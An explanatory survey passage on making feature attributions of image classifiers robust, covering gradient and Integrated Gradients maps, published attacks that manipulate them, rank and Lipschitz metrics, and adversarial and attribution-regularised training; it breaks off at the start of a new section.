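# Methods for making feature attributions robust

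## What is a robust attribution, and how is it measured?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction by a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a text, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The vector of these scores is an attribution map. For images, researchers usually display it as a heatmap over the picture and often call it a saliency map. A doctor might use such a map to see which region of a scan led a network to report a tumour, and an engineer might use one to check whether a network relies on something irrelevant.

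These uses assume that attribution maps are somewhat stable. If two scans look identical and the network puts them in the same class, their maps should be very similar, but since 2017 researchers have shown that they often are not. The survey *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models* (Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a COVID-19 patient's X-ray. After an imperceptible change to the pixels, the network still detects the infection, but the attribution map is different. Attribution robustness describes how little the map changes under the worst input change within some limit. It is also called stability or low sensitivity.

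### Attribution maps from gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, motivated it with a linear model, whose score for a class is S(x) = w·x + b. Here the size of each weight in w shows how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates its score by a linear function, with

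w = ∂S/∂x, evaluated at x₀.

The absolute values of w form the map. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest value across the colour channels. Computing the map takes only one backward pass through the network.

The gradient describes the network only in the immediate vicinity of the input, so it can miss a variable that determined the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example built from a ReLU, the standard activation function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, so x receives no credit, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

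Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), accumulates gradients on the way to the input instead of reading off one gradient at the end. The user picks a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, for images typically an all-black picture, and the method follows the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Its average is ½, and multiplied by the distance 2 this gives a score of 1, exactly the change in output. That is no coincidence. By the fundamental theorem of calculus for path integrals, IG scores always satisfy

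Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′),

a property called completeness. In practice a sum over 20 to 300 gradient evaluations replaces the integral.

Any path from baseline to input yields scores with the same total, so completeness does not single out IG. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line on the grounds that, among path methods, it is the only one that treats interchangeable variables alike (symmetry). *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples that others found to the original uniqueness claims, and gives sets of axioms that do characterise IG. More recently, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that other paths also keep completeness, though possibly not symmetry.

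Completeness fixes the sum of the IG scores but not their distribution, so it does not guarantee robustness. If a small change to the input preserves the network's output, the scores must still add up to the same total, but the axiom allows them to shift to entirely different pixels.

### Attacks on the map

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, turned this possibility into an optimisation problem, in a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. Let I(x) be the attribution map for input x, normalised so that its scores sum to one, and let D measure the difference between two maps. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

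maximise D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged predicted class.

The bound on ‖δ‖∞ means that no single pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. Normalising the scores prevents an attacker from succeeding just by shrinking them all by the same factor, which would leave the relative importance of the pixels unchanged.

Their iterative attack works as follows.

1. Compute the map of the original image and choose a differentiable D. In the top-k version, D is the negative of the total score now held by the k pixels that originally ranked highest, so that raising D drains importance from them. In the mass-centre version, D is the distance between the old and new centres of mass of the map. A third version takes as D the total score inside a region that the attacker has picked.
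2. Compute the gradient of D with respect to the pixels of the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step, up or down according to the sign of that gradient.
4. Clip any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat for a set number of rounds. Among all the images visited, keep those that the network still assigns to the original class, and return the one with the largest D.

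The class constraint therefore does not affect the search and only filters the candidates at the end. Later implementations differ on such details. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) uses a version that stops the loop as soon as the predicted class changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues ran their attacks for 300 rounds on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, using 512 correctly classified pictures from ImageNet, a thousand-class photograph collection. They attacked the input gradient, IG and DeepLIFT, a method that propagates relevance scores backwards through the network. The attacks changed the maps drastically without changing the predicted label or significantly moving the confidence. In one picture of a trailer truck, the region version shifted the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the vehicle. IG was the hardest to attack. For comparison, the researchers also added or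 subtracted ε at random for each pixel. The optimised attacks did far more damage, but at ε = 8 even the random changes left, on average, less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels in place. This suggests that much of the fine ordering in such maps is fragile even without an adversary.

In a network with a single layer of weights followed by a nonlinearity, the input direction that changes the attribution map fastest also changes the prediction fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues showed analytically that the two directions can differ in a network with two layers. They then measured the angle between these directions for 1,000 small colour images from CIFAR-10 and found that in a deep network they can be close to orthogonal. An attacker can therefore alter the explanation while barely changing the class score.

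Scrambling a map is one goal, and dictating its content is a more ambitious one. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, fix a target map hᵗ in advance and look for an image whose explanation reproduces it. With h for the attribution method and g for the network's output, they minimise

‖h(x_adv) − hᵗ‖² + γ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖²

by gradient descent on the image x_adv. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second holds the entire output vector near its original value, which is a stricter demand than keeping the winning class, though the objective imposes it as a penalty with weight γ and not as a hard constraint. After each step the procedure clamps the pixels to valid values. The formula contains no explicit ε, so the authors checked afterwards, with three image-similarity measures, that the perturbation had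 stayed small.

They tested each of six explanation methods on 100 images, using VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier. They took each target map from a second, randomly chosen image, so a photograph of a dog could receive the explanation of a cat. The predicted class never changed, and the output vector typically moved by about a thousandth. They also made the attribution map of an ordinary photograph display the sentence "this explanation was manipulated". Results were comparable on three other architectures. The experiment shows that a manipulated map can look sensible, which rules out reading the earlier work as evidence that perturbed maps are merely noisy and that a careful user would notice.

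### Why the attacks need a smooth substitute

Both attacks follow the gradient of a quantity that depends on the map, and the map itself consists of gradients. They therefore need second derivatives. To first order, the input gradient changes under a small perturbation by

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ,

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the input. In a network of ReLUs, H is zero almost everywhere. Such a network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions, has a constant gradient inside each, and switches abruptly to another gradient at the borders. The map does change when an image crosses a border, but from inside a region the attacker has no derivative that would indicate where the nearest useful border lies. For IG a part of the derivative survives, through the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ), while the part that registers how the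 gradients along the path rearrange themselves vanishes as well.

Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues solve this in the same way. During the attack they replace each ReLU with softplus,

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)),

which approaches the ReLU as β grows but bends smoothly instead of having a kink. Its second derivative is β·σ(βx)·(1 − σ(βx)), with σ the sigmoid function. This expression peaks at β/4 where the kink used to be and fades within a few multiples of 1/β on either side. A large β gives a faithful copy of the network, with the curvature squeezed into very narrow bands. A small β spreads the curvature out, so that the attacker can detect a border from further away, at the price of working on a network that resembles the real one less.

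The substitute only serves to find the perturbation. Both groups then feed the finished image to the original ReLU network, and the attack counts only if it succeeds there. To get the benefit of both regimes, Dombrowski and colleagues raise β from 10 to 100 in the course of the optimisation, which gave slightly better results. On DenseNet-121 they had to go from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus copy produced maps unlike those of the real network. Ivankay and colleagues keep the ReLU network and swap in the softplus formula for the second derivative alone. They report that the choice of β significantly influences how robust a model appears. A weak attack and a robust network can thus produce the same number, and anyone comparing results across papers needs to know which β the attacker used. (Softplus also serves as a defence, when designers build it into the network for good.)

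Curvature also explains why image size matters. In the simplest vulnerable model, S = g(w·x), perturbing each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight changes every importance score by a relative amount ε‖w‖₁·g″/g′, as Ghorbani and colleagues derive. For a purely linear model, the second derivative g″ is zero, so the attribution map cannot change. Otherwise, even if the Euclidean length of w is fixed, the sum of absolute weights ‖w‖₁ can grow with the square root of the number of inputs, so many invisible changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the scores. Consistent with this, attacks in their experiments were less effective on the small CIFAR-10 images than on the ImageNet photographs.

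### Putting a number on robustness

Ivankay and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition of attributional robustness. They define it as one minus the largest dissimilarity between a target map and the map of any permitted input, a definition general enough to cover most others. The target is usually the map of the unperturbed input, and a permitted input is again one that lies within ε of it and has the same predicted class. Running an attack on a deep network can't establish this maximum exactly, because the perturbation it finds may not be the worst one. The reported robustness is therefore optimistic unless a proof backs it up.

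Papers usually measure the dissimilarity between two attribution maps by comparing their feature rankings, with either top-k intersection or Kendall's tau. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-scored features that remain among the top k after the attack. Kendall's tau uses the whole ranking. It is the number of feature pairs that both maps put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

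Suppose a model has five input features, A to E, with attribution scores (5, 4, 3, 2, 1), and an attack changes these to (5, 3, 4, 1, 2). The top two features change from A and B to A and C, so the top-2 intersection is 50%. Of the ten pairs of features, eight keep their order and two (B with C, D with E) swap, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. With k = 3, the intersection would be 100% because A, B and C still have the three highest scores, so the choice of k can determine whether an attack appears successful.

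Ghorbani and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 0.8 in the example. In *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019), Chen, Wu and colleagues switched to Kendall's tau because they found that Spearman's coefficient was often too high for maps that had visibly changed on two of their datasets, GTSRB (traffic signs) and Flower. Tau gave lower values that better matched visual inspection. Later work on robust training mostly reports the two measures they chose, tau and top-k intersection.

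The two measures can diverge widely. For naturally trained networks, meaning networks trained in the ordinary way on unperturbed data, Chen and colleagues report these averages after an attack on IG maps:

| Dataset | k | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 46.61% | 0.1758 |
| Flower | 1,000 | 8.12% | 0.4978 |

The Flower network is much more fragile than the MNIST network when measured by top-k intersection, but less fragile when measured by tau. Some of this disagreement comes from the images. A Flower picture has 128 × 128 pixels, so with one score per pixel, two unrelated maps would share about 6% of their top 1,000 pixels by chance. The attack reduced the overlap almost to this level, while about three quarters of all pixel pairs kept their order. Chen and colleagues also allowed larger changes on MNIST, where each pixel could change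 by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, than on Flower, where the limit was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, roughly a tenth as much. They found the attack unstable on graphics processors, so they ran it three times per image and kept the run with the lowest tau. Such figures can be used to compare models tested under the same protocol, but hardly to compare results across datasets or papers. There is a separate dispute about whether the measures capture what a human reader of the map cares about.

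Rank measures change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to optimise a smooth substitute, such as the total score of the original top k features or the Pearson correlation between the two attribution maps, which Ivankay and colleagues use.

The third common measure relates the change in the map to the size of the change in the input. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. Applied to the whole input space this asks too much of an explanation, since nobody expects similar maps for images that have nothing in common. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, therefore proposed a local estimate, in which f(x) is the attribution map:

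L̂(x) = max ‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖₂ / ‖x − x̃‖₂, over all x̃ within ε of x.

The two maps in the five-feature example are a Euclidean distance of 2 apart. If the perturbation that produced this difference had length 0.1, the ratio would be 20, so L̂ would be at least 20. Many explanation methods provide no gradient to guide the search for the maximum, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a technique for black-box functions that are slow to evaluate, with a limit of 200 evaluations per input. For categorical data, where a tiny perturbation has no meaning, they searched only test-set examples within ε of the input. In one of their image tests, a network classified a photograph as a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308 and a nearly indistinguishable copy with probability 0.7307, but the two gradient maps looked very different.

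The authors stress that no value of L̂ is ideal in itself and use it only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need caution, because doubling all the scores in a map doubles L̂ but leaves top-k intersection and tau unchanged. The Lipschitz view is, however, well suited to proofs. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a global Lipschitz constant for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input. The constant is proportional to the largest gradient of the model, falls as the noise grows, and does not depend on the number of input features.

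### Where a remedy can act

Ghorbani and colleagues insist that their attacks do not show the attribution methods to be broken. The input gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity at both the original and the perturbed image, and it differs between them because the network behaves differently at the two points. On this view, the natural remedy is to change the network's training or components. The alternative is to keep the network and compute a smoother explanation that does not follow every local change in the gradient.

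| Group of methods | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training losses | The network's weights, through an extra term in the training objective | Chen and colleagues penalise large IG scores of the loss between an input and its worst neighbour within ε |
| Architectures | The components of the network, such as its activation functions | Softplus in place of ReLU |
| Methods that act on the explanation | The computation of the map, while the predictions stay the same | SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies |

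## Does adversarial training already make attributions robust?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small perturbation that makes a network misclassify them. It is meant to stabilise predictions, but it also changes the gradients that make up an attribution map. In published comparisons on image data, it usually makes the maps considerably more stable too. There is at least one clear exception, and the proofs that might explain the effect apply to much simpler networks than those in the experiments.

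### The objective and its effect on gradients

Natural training minimises the average loss L(x, y; θ) over the training examples, where y is the correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues proposed minimising the worst loss in the neighbourhood of each example instead:

min over θ of E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within ε of x, then moves and clips the pixels as the attribution attack of Ghorbani and colleagues does. Despite its name, PGD takes steps that increase the loss, rather than the change in the map, so it needs no second derivatives. The optimiser then updates the weights using the perturbed image. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues ran 40 steps of size 0.01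 with ε = 0.3.

To first order, the worst loss within the budget is L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, so minimising it shrinks the input gradient of the loss. If the loss were flat at x but steep nearby, it would still be high at some perturbed point, so minimising the worst loss tends to flatten the loss across the whole neighbourhood. A gradient that is small throughout a region can't change much in absolute terms within it.

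This argument doesn't settle the matter, because top-k intersection and Kendall's tau stay the same if the gradient and its fluctuations shrink by the same factor. A flat loss also doesn't guarantee a steady gradient. The function 0.001·sin(1000x) never varies by more than 0.002, yet its slope swings from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.003. Real networks may not look like this, but *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) gives an example of a two-layer network in which the kinks of the ReLU turn the gradient sharply between two nearby points. Chen and colleagues prove that adversarial training is a weak form of attribution regularisation, because changes in the attribution scores can cancel out in the quantity that adversarial training controls. How much adversarial training helps therefore has to be measured empirically.

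### Comparisons with natural training

Chen and colleagues trained networks of the same architecture naturally and adversarially on four datasets, including Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing). They then attacked the IG maps with the top-k attack of Ghorbani and colleagues, using the same ε as in training, and averaged the results over the test images the network classified correctly. In each cell below, the first figure is for natural training and the second for adversarial training. Accuracy is measured on unperturbed test images.

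| Dataset | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 46.61% → 62.56% | 0.1758 → 0.2422 | 99.17% → 98.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39.01% → 46.12% | 0.4610 → 0.6251 | 90.86% → 85.73% |
| GTSRB | 54.16% → 68.85% | 0.6790 → 0.7520 | 98.57% → 97.59% |
| Flower | 8.12% → 55.87% | 0.4978 → 0.7784 | 86.76% → 83.82% |

Both measures improved on every dataset, while accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 5.1 percentage points. The gain on Flower is by far the largest, but it comes from a test set of only 136 images. Given the accuracies, the averages must have been taken over 118 images for the natural network and 114 for the adversarial one. A gain of 48 points is very unlikely to be due to sampling, though a difference of two or three points on this dataset would mean little. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the adversarial networks also received 100,000 weight updates and the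 natural ones 25,000, so the loss was not the only difference between them. On GTSRB and Flower, both kinds received 70,000.

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, made the same comparison with larger networks (WideResNets). They also attacked IG maps with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, using ε = 8/255, and averaged over 1,000 random test images. Two of their datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers photographed from the street), were new to the comparison.

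| Dataset | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.25% → 69.00% | 0.4917 → 0.7227 | 95.26% → 87.32% |
| SVHN | 60.43% → 39.67% | 0.5650 → 0.5556 | 95.66% → 92.84% |
| GTSRB | 68.74% → 86.13% | 0.7648 → 0.8842 | 99.43% → 98.36% |
| Flower | 38.22% → 80.84% | 0.5643 → 0.8414 | 93.91% → 92.64% |

The earlier result holds on three of the four datasets, although the baseline scores differ (the naturally trained Flower network scores 38.22% here and 8.12% in Chen and colleagues' work). On SVHN, adversarial training lowered top-k intersection by about 21 points but left tau almost unchanged. So the overall pixel ranking was about as stable as before, but the attack displaced far more of the highest-scored pixels, which are the ones a user would look at.

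Failed training does not explain the SVHN result. Under a 40-step PGD attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 50.12% of the images correctly, against 0% for the naturally trained network. The cause of the drop is hard to identify because SVHN was the only dataset for which Singh and colleagues used a narrower network, so the images and the architecture changed together. This one row does not overturn the other seven, but it does refute the idea that robust predictions automatically bring robust attributions.

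Measured robustness also depends on the attack. Singh and colleagues ran the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on CIFAR-10, using the maps of other, randomly chosen images as targets. For the adversarially trained network, the top-k intersection between the original and manipulated maps was only 31.81% and tau was 0.3629, about half the values under the untargeted attack. The two tests may not be equally strict, because the targeted attack in its original form sets no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. Still, a figure such as 69% describes resistance to one attack, and another attack may produce a lower one.

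There is also a question about what the comparison measures. An attribution attack must preserve the predicted class, but it may change the confidence considerably. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual notion of attributional robustness for largely ignoring such differences in the output, and argue that a metric should reveal weaknesses of the attribution method and not those of the network. Completeness makes the connection precise for IG. If A(x) is the IG map and F the class score, then, as Singh and colleagues show,

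|F(x) − F(x + δ)| ≤ ‖A(x) − A(x + δ)‖₁.

When the score changes, the attribution map must change by at least as much in total. Adversarial training makes the score more stable and so reduces this forced change, which may explain some of its advantage over natural training. However, the map can still change when the score stays constant.

### Gradients that resemble the image

Before researchers measured attribution robustness, they had noticed that adversarial training makes the outlines of the object visible in a network's gradient map, which usually looks like noise after natural training. Singh and colleagues measured this roughly on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. They fitted a box around the high scores in the gradient map and counted how often it sufficiently overlapped the true box around the bird. The share rose from 50.2% with natural training to 66.73% with adversarial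 training, while classification accuracy fell from 81.12% to 70.3%.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, offer an explanation for the change in appearance. They compare two quantities. The robustness ρ(x) is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, in other words the Euclidean length of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The alignment measures how closely the gradient of the score Ψ points along the image itself:

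α(x) = |⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖.

For a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of Ψ(x) = ⟨x, z⟩, the gradient is z everywhere, and the two quantities both equal ‖x‖ times the absolute cosine of the angle between x and z. For a given x, the classifier is therefore more robust the closer its gradient is to parallel with x. For example, the input x = (3, 4) has length 5. With z = (1, 0), the boundary is the vertical axis, and x lies 3 away from it. With z = (3, 4), the gradient is parallel to x, and the distance is 5, the largest possible for this input.

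The true distance ρ is hard to compute for deep networks, so Etmann and colleagues use a substitute. For each competing class, they divide the gap between the winning score and the competitor's score by the length of the difference between the two scores' gradients, then take the smallest ratio. This linearised robustness again equals an alignment exactly if the network uses ReLUs and has no bias terms. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its scores by the same number, so Ψ(x) = ⟨x, ∇Ψ(x)⟩, as in the linear case. The alignment here uses the gradient of the difference between the winning score and the closest competitor's score, not the usual map for the winning class alone.

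Most real networks do have biases, and for them only an upper bound remains:

linearised robustness ≤ alignment + |β| / ‖g‖,

where g is the gradient of the score difference and β is the contribution of the biases to it. If the last term is small, a robust network must have an aligned gradient. If it is large, the network can be robust without much alignment. Passing from the score difference to the ordinary map for the winning class adds another error term.

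Etmann and colleagues tested the relation between robustness and alignment on 16 MNIST networks and on several versions of ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier. They used double backpropagation instead of adversarial training. This method adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the training loss, and varying the weight of that penalty gave them networks with different degrees of robustness. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, but on MNIST it levelled off as the bias terms gained influence. Across individual images, robustness and alignment were highly correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. The theory therefore describes a tendency across networks, and a user can't use it to judge whether the map of a particular photograph is trustworthy.

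Alignment and stability are different properties of a gradient. Singh and colleagues connect them by arguing that if the gradient map nearly reproduces the image, two images that look alike must have similar maps, and they build a training method on this idea. But the linear case, where the theory is cleanest, doesn't support this argument, because the gradient there is z at every input and so is perfectly stable whether or not it resembles the image. Etmann and colleagues point out that alignment also depends on how the pixels are encoded, since shifting or normalising their values changes it.

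### Sparse and stable Integrated Gradients

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) address stability more directly in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, published at ICML in 2020. They ask whether adversarial training makes IG maps more stable and also sparser, with negligible scores for irrelevant features. Their proofs cover one-layer networks, such as logistic regression, with a loss of the form g(−y⟨w, x⟩), where y is +1 or −1 and g is convex and never decreases.

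For such a network the worst perturbation has a simple formula. It shifts each feature by ε, against the sign of its weight if y = +1 and with that sign if y = −1, which turns the loss into

g(ε‖w‖₁ − y⟨w, x⟩).

Adversarial training penalizes large weights, so a feature keeps a large weight only if it predicts the label well enough. Let a be the average of y·xᵢ, which measures how strongly feature i is associated with the label once the features are suitably centred. If the feature is independent of the others given the label and has a positive weight, the change in its weight over an average training step is at most a positive factor times (a − ε). With a = 0.05, the weight shrinks when ε = 0.1, but the bound allows it to grow when ε = 0, which is natural training. In a one-layer network, a feature's IG score is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so a weight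 near zero means a score near zero. However, the theorem describes a single average step, not the weights at the end of training.

The result on stability is an exact equality:

L(x) + max ‖IG of the loss from x to x′‖₁ = max L(x + δ),

where both maxima run over changes of at most ε per feature. The left side is natural training with a penalty on unstable attributions, and the right side is adversarial training. To see why they coincide, recall that IG scores add up to the change in the function, here the rise in the loss. The worst perturbation of a one-layer network moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so all the scores have the same sign and their absolute values have the same sum as the scores themselves. In a deep network some features can push the loss up while others pull it down, and the equality no longer holds in general.

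Even for one layer, the theorem attributes the loss along a path from the original input to the perturbed one, whereas a user normally wants the class score attributed from a fixed baseline. Chalasani and colleagues justify this substitution by intuition. The input gradient of a one-layer network also always points along w, so a perturbation can rescale the gradient map but can't reorder it, as attacks on deep networks do. In supplementary material, Chalasani and colleagues also cite a related 2019 result by Yeh and colleagues, whose very different analysis likens adversarial training to smoothing a gradient explanation, which lowers its sensitivity.

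For deep networks, Chalasani and colleagues measured sparseness but not stability. They used the Gini index of the absolute scores, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features hold most of the total. Adversarial training raised the index for IG maps by 0.06 on MNIST, 0.06 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, and lowered accuracy by 0.8%, 4.7% and 0.57% respectively. As a control, they trained networks without adversarial examples but with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. This raised the index by only 0.004, 0.008 and 0.022. But in logistic regression on two tabular datasets, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. The mechanism in the proof, small weights for weak features, therefore fits the logistic regression results but does not seem to explain those for deep networks.

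*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) finds that sets of pixels that provably suffice for a prediction tend to be smaller in an adversarially trained MNIST network than in a naturally trained one, which is consistent with the earlier sparseness measurements. A smaller set is easier to read, but its size alone doesn't show that the explanation would withstand an attack.

### Cross entropy of attacks

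Ordinary adversarial training uses images perturbed to increase the loss, while an attack on attributions perturbs images to change the attribution map. Training can also target the map, usually by penalizing changes to it. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) reports that such a penalty made gradient maps on MNIST significantly more robust with little effect on accuracy.

The obstacle is the amount of computation required. In the MNIST experiments of Chen and colleagues, adversarial training computes one loss gradient in each of its 40 attack steps. Their penalty on IG also takes 40 steps, but each step differentiates a sum of ten gradients, and the weight update then differentiates a sum of fifty. They used the coarser sum in the search for the perturbed image because that search took most of the training time.

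A 2024 objective called cross entropy of attacks aims to avoid much of this computation. It applies cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, to attacked inputs instead of adding a penalty that compares two attribution maps. Without an attribution term, the weight update needs no second derivatives, which would explain at least part of the speedup. On image data, its developer reports training 2 to 10 times faster than with regularisation-based objectives, and a top-k intersection 3.5% to 6.2% higher. Both comparisons are with attribution penalties, so they don't show how much the objective improves on ordinary adversarial training.

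## Can training penalise changes in the attribution map directly?

Researchers can add a term to the training loss that grows with the change in the attribution map between an input and its worst neighbour within ε. On small image datasets, such penalties from 2019 and 2020 mostly made maps more stable than adversarial training did. But they slow training, and whether they also protect the predictions depends on how the penalty measures the change in the map.

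### Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen and colleagues start from a general objective in which each training example contributes

L(x) + λ · max s(IG(x, x′)), over all x′ within ε of x.

As in the theorem of Chalasani and colleagues, each entry of IG(x, x′) is one pixel's contribution to the change in the loss along the path from the training image x to a perturbed copy x′. The size function s reduces the entries to one number, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

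Suppose that s simply adds up the entries and that λ = 1. By completeness the entries sum to L(x′) − L(x), so the objective becomes

L(x) + max [L(x′) − L(x)] = max L(x′),

which is adversarial training. This choice of s has a blind spot. If one pixel raises the loss by 3 on the way to x′ and another lowers it by 3, the attributions are (+3, −3) and their sum is 0. Adversarial training has nothing to penalise, although both pixels have had a large effect. The 1-norm, which adds up absolute values, is 6.

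Chen and colleagues build two training methods on this norm. IG-NORM adds it to the natural loss:

L(x) + λ · max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁.

IG-SUM-NORM combines the sum and the norm, s = sum + β‖·‖₁, with λ = 1. By the same completeness argument the objective is then

max [L(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁],

in other words adversarial training with an extra attribution term. With β = 0.1, the value they used on MNIST, the extra term in the example is 0.6.

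The general objective also covers some older methods. If the integral is cut to its first term, the penalty becomes a norm of the input gradient at x, a penalty Drucker and LeCun published in 1992. Chen and colleagues also formulate a version that limits the average perturbation over the dataset instead of the perturbation of each image. They prove that the two versions are closely related and use the per-image version in their experiments.

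Each training update has two steps.

1. **Attack step.** Hold the weights fixed and run PGD from a random start within ε to find an x* that makes the inner term large. For IG-NORM this term is ‖IG(x, x*)‖₁, and for IG-SUM-NORM it is L(x*) + β‖IG(x, x*)‖₁.
2. **Gradient step.** Hold x* fixed, compute the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the weights, and update them.

Because both steps differentiate IG, both need second derivatives.

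### When the norm and the sum coincide

For one-layer networks, Chen and colleagues prove the same equality as Chalasani and colleagues, which makes IG-NORM with λ = 1 identical to adversarial training.

Write the loss as g(z), where z = −y⟨w, x⟩. A perturbation Δ changes z by d = −y⟨w, Δ⟩, and the attribution of feature i is

−y wᵢΔᵢ · [g(z + d) − g(z)] / d.

The fraction is the average slope of g between z and z + d (or its derivative at z, if d = 0). Because g is convex and never decreases, this slope is never negative and never falls as d grows. If an attacker has found the attributions (+3, −3), reversing the shift of the second feature makes its attribution positive and increases d. The slope is then at least as large as before, so both attributions are at least +3. The attributions therefore don't cancel at the worst perturbation, and their norm equals their sum.

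In a deep network, reversing the shift of one pixel may move the image into a region with quite different gradients, so the norm can impose a stricter requirement than adversarial training does.

### Gains over adversarial training

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on the same four datasets as in their earlier comparison and again attacked IG maps. Adversarial accuracy here is accuracy under a PGD attack with the same ε as in training.

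| Dataset | Training | Top-k intersection | Kendall's tau | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial | 62.56% | 0.2422 | 98.40% | 92.47% |
| | IG-NORM | 71.36% | 0.2841 | 98.74% | 81.43% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.45% | 0.3111 | 98.34% | 88.17% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 46.12% | 0.6251 | 85.73% | 73.01% |
| | IG-NORM | 59.22% | 0.6171 | 85.13% | 65.95% |
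| | IG-SUM-NORM | 72.08% | 0.6747 | 85.44% | 70.26% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 68.85% | 0.7520 | 97.59% | 83.24% |
| | IG-NORM | 74.81% | 0.7555 | 97.02% | 75.24% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 74.04% | 0.7684 | 95.68% | 77.12% |
| Flower | Adversarial | 55.87% | 0.7784 | 83.82% | 41.91% |
| | IG-NORM | 64.68% | 0.7591 | 85.29% | 24.26% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 66.33% | 0.7974 | 82.35% | 47.06% |

IG-SUM-NORM beat adversarial training on both attribution measures on every dataset, with top-k intersection 5 to 26 points higher. On Flower, the intersection rose from 55.87% to 66.33%. IG-NORM was less consistent, with a slightly lower tau than adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower. Adversarial accuracy fell in most cases and rose only for IG-SUM-NORM on Flower, from 57 to 64 correct images out of 136.

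The advantage also depends on the kind of map, so protecting one attribution method doesn't automatically protect another. When Chen and colleagues attacked input gradients instead of IG, IG-SUM-NORM still outperformed adversarial training on three datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST adversarial training scored 58.37% and IG-SUM-NORM 54.91%.

Some of the gain may come from tuning. Chen and colleagues tried three values of λ or β and kept the one with the best attribution robustness. They similarly chose the number of segments that approximate the IG integral in the gradient step. For IG-NORM on MNIST they tried ten numbers, from 10 to 100. Top-k intersection moved up and down across these runs, with a maximum of 71.36% at 50 segments and a minimum of 59.70% at 100, even though more segments approximate the integral better and should improve the results until they level off. Nine of the ten runs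 beat the 62.56% of adversarial training, so the advantage on MNIST is probably real, but the published figure is the best of ten. The two runs with the lowest top-k intersection also had the highest adversarial accuracy, about 89%, which hints that there can be a trade-off between the two kinds of robustness.

### A penalty that stays large

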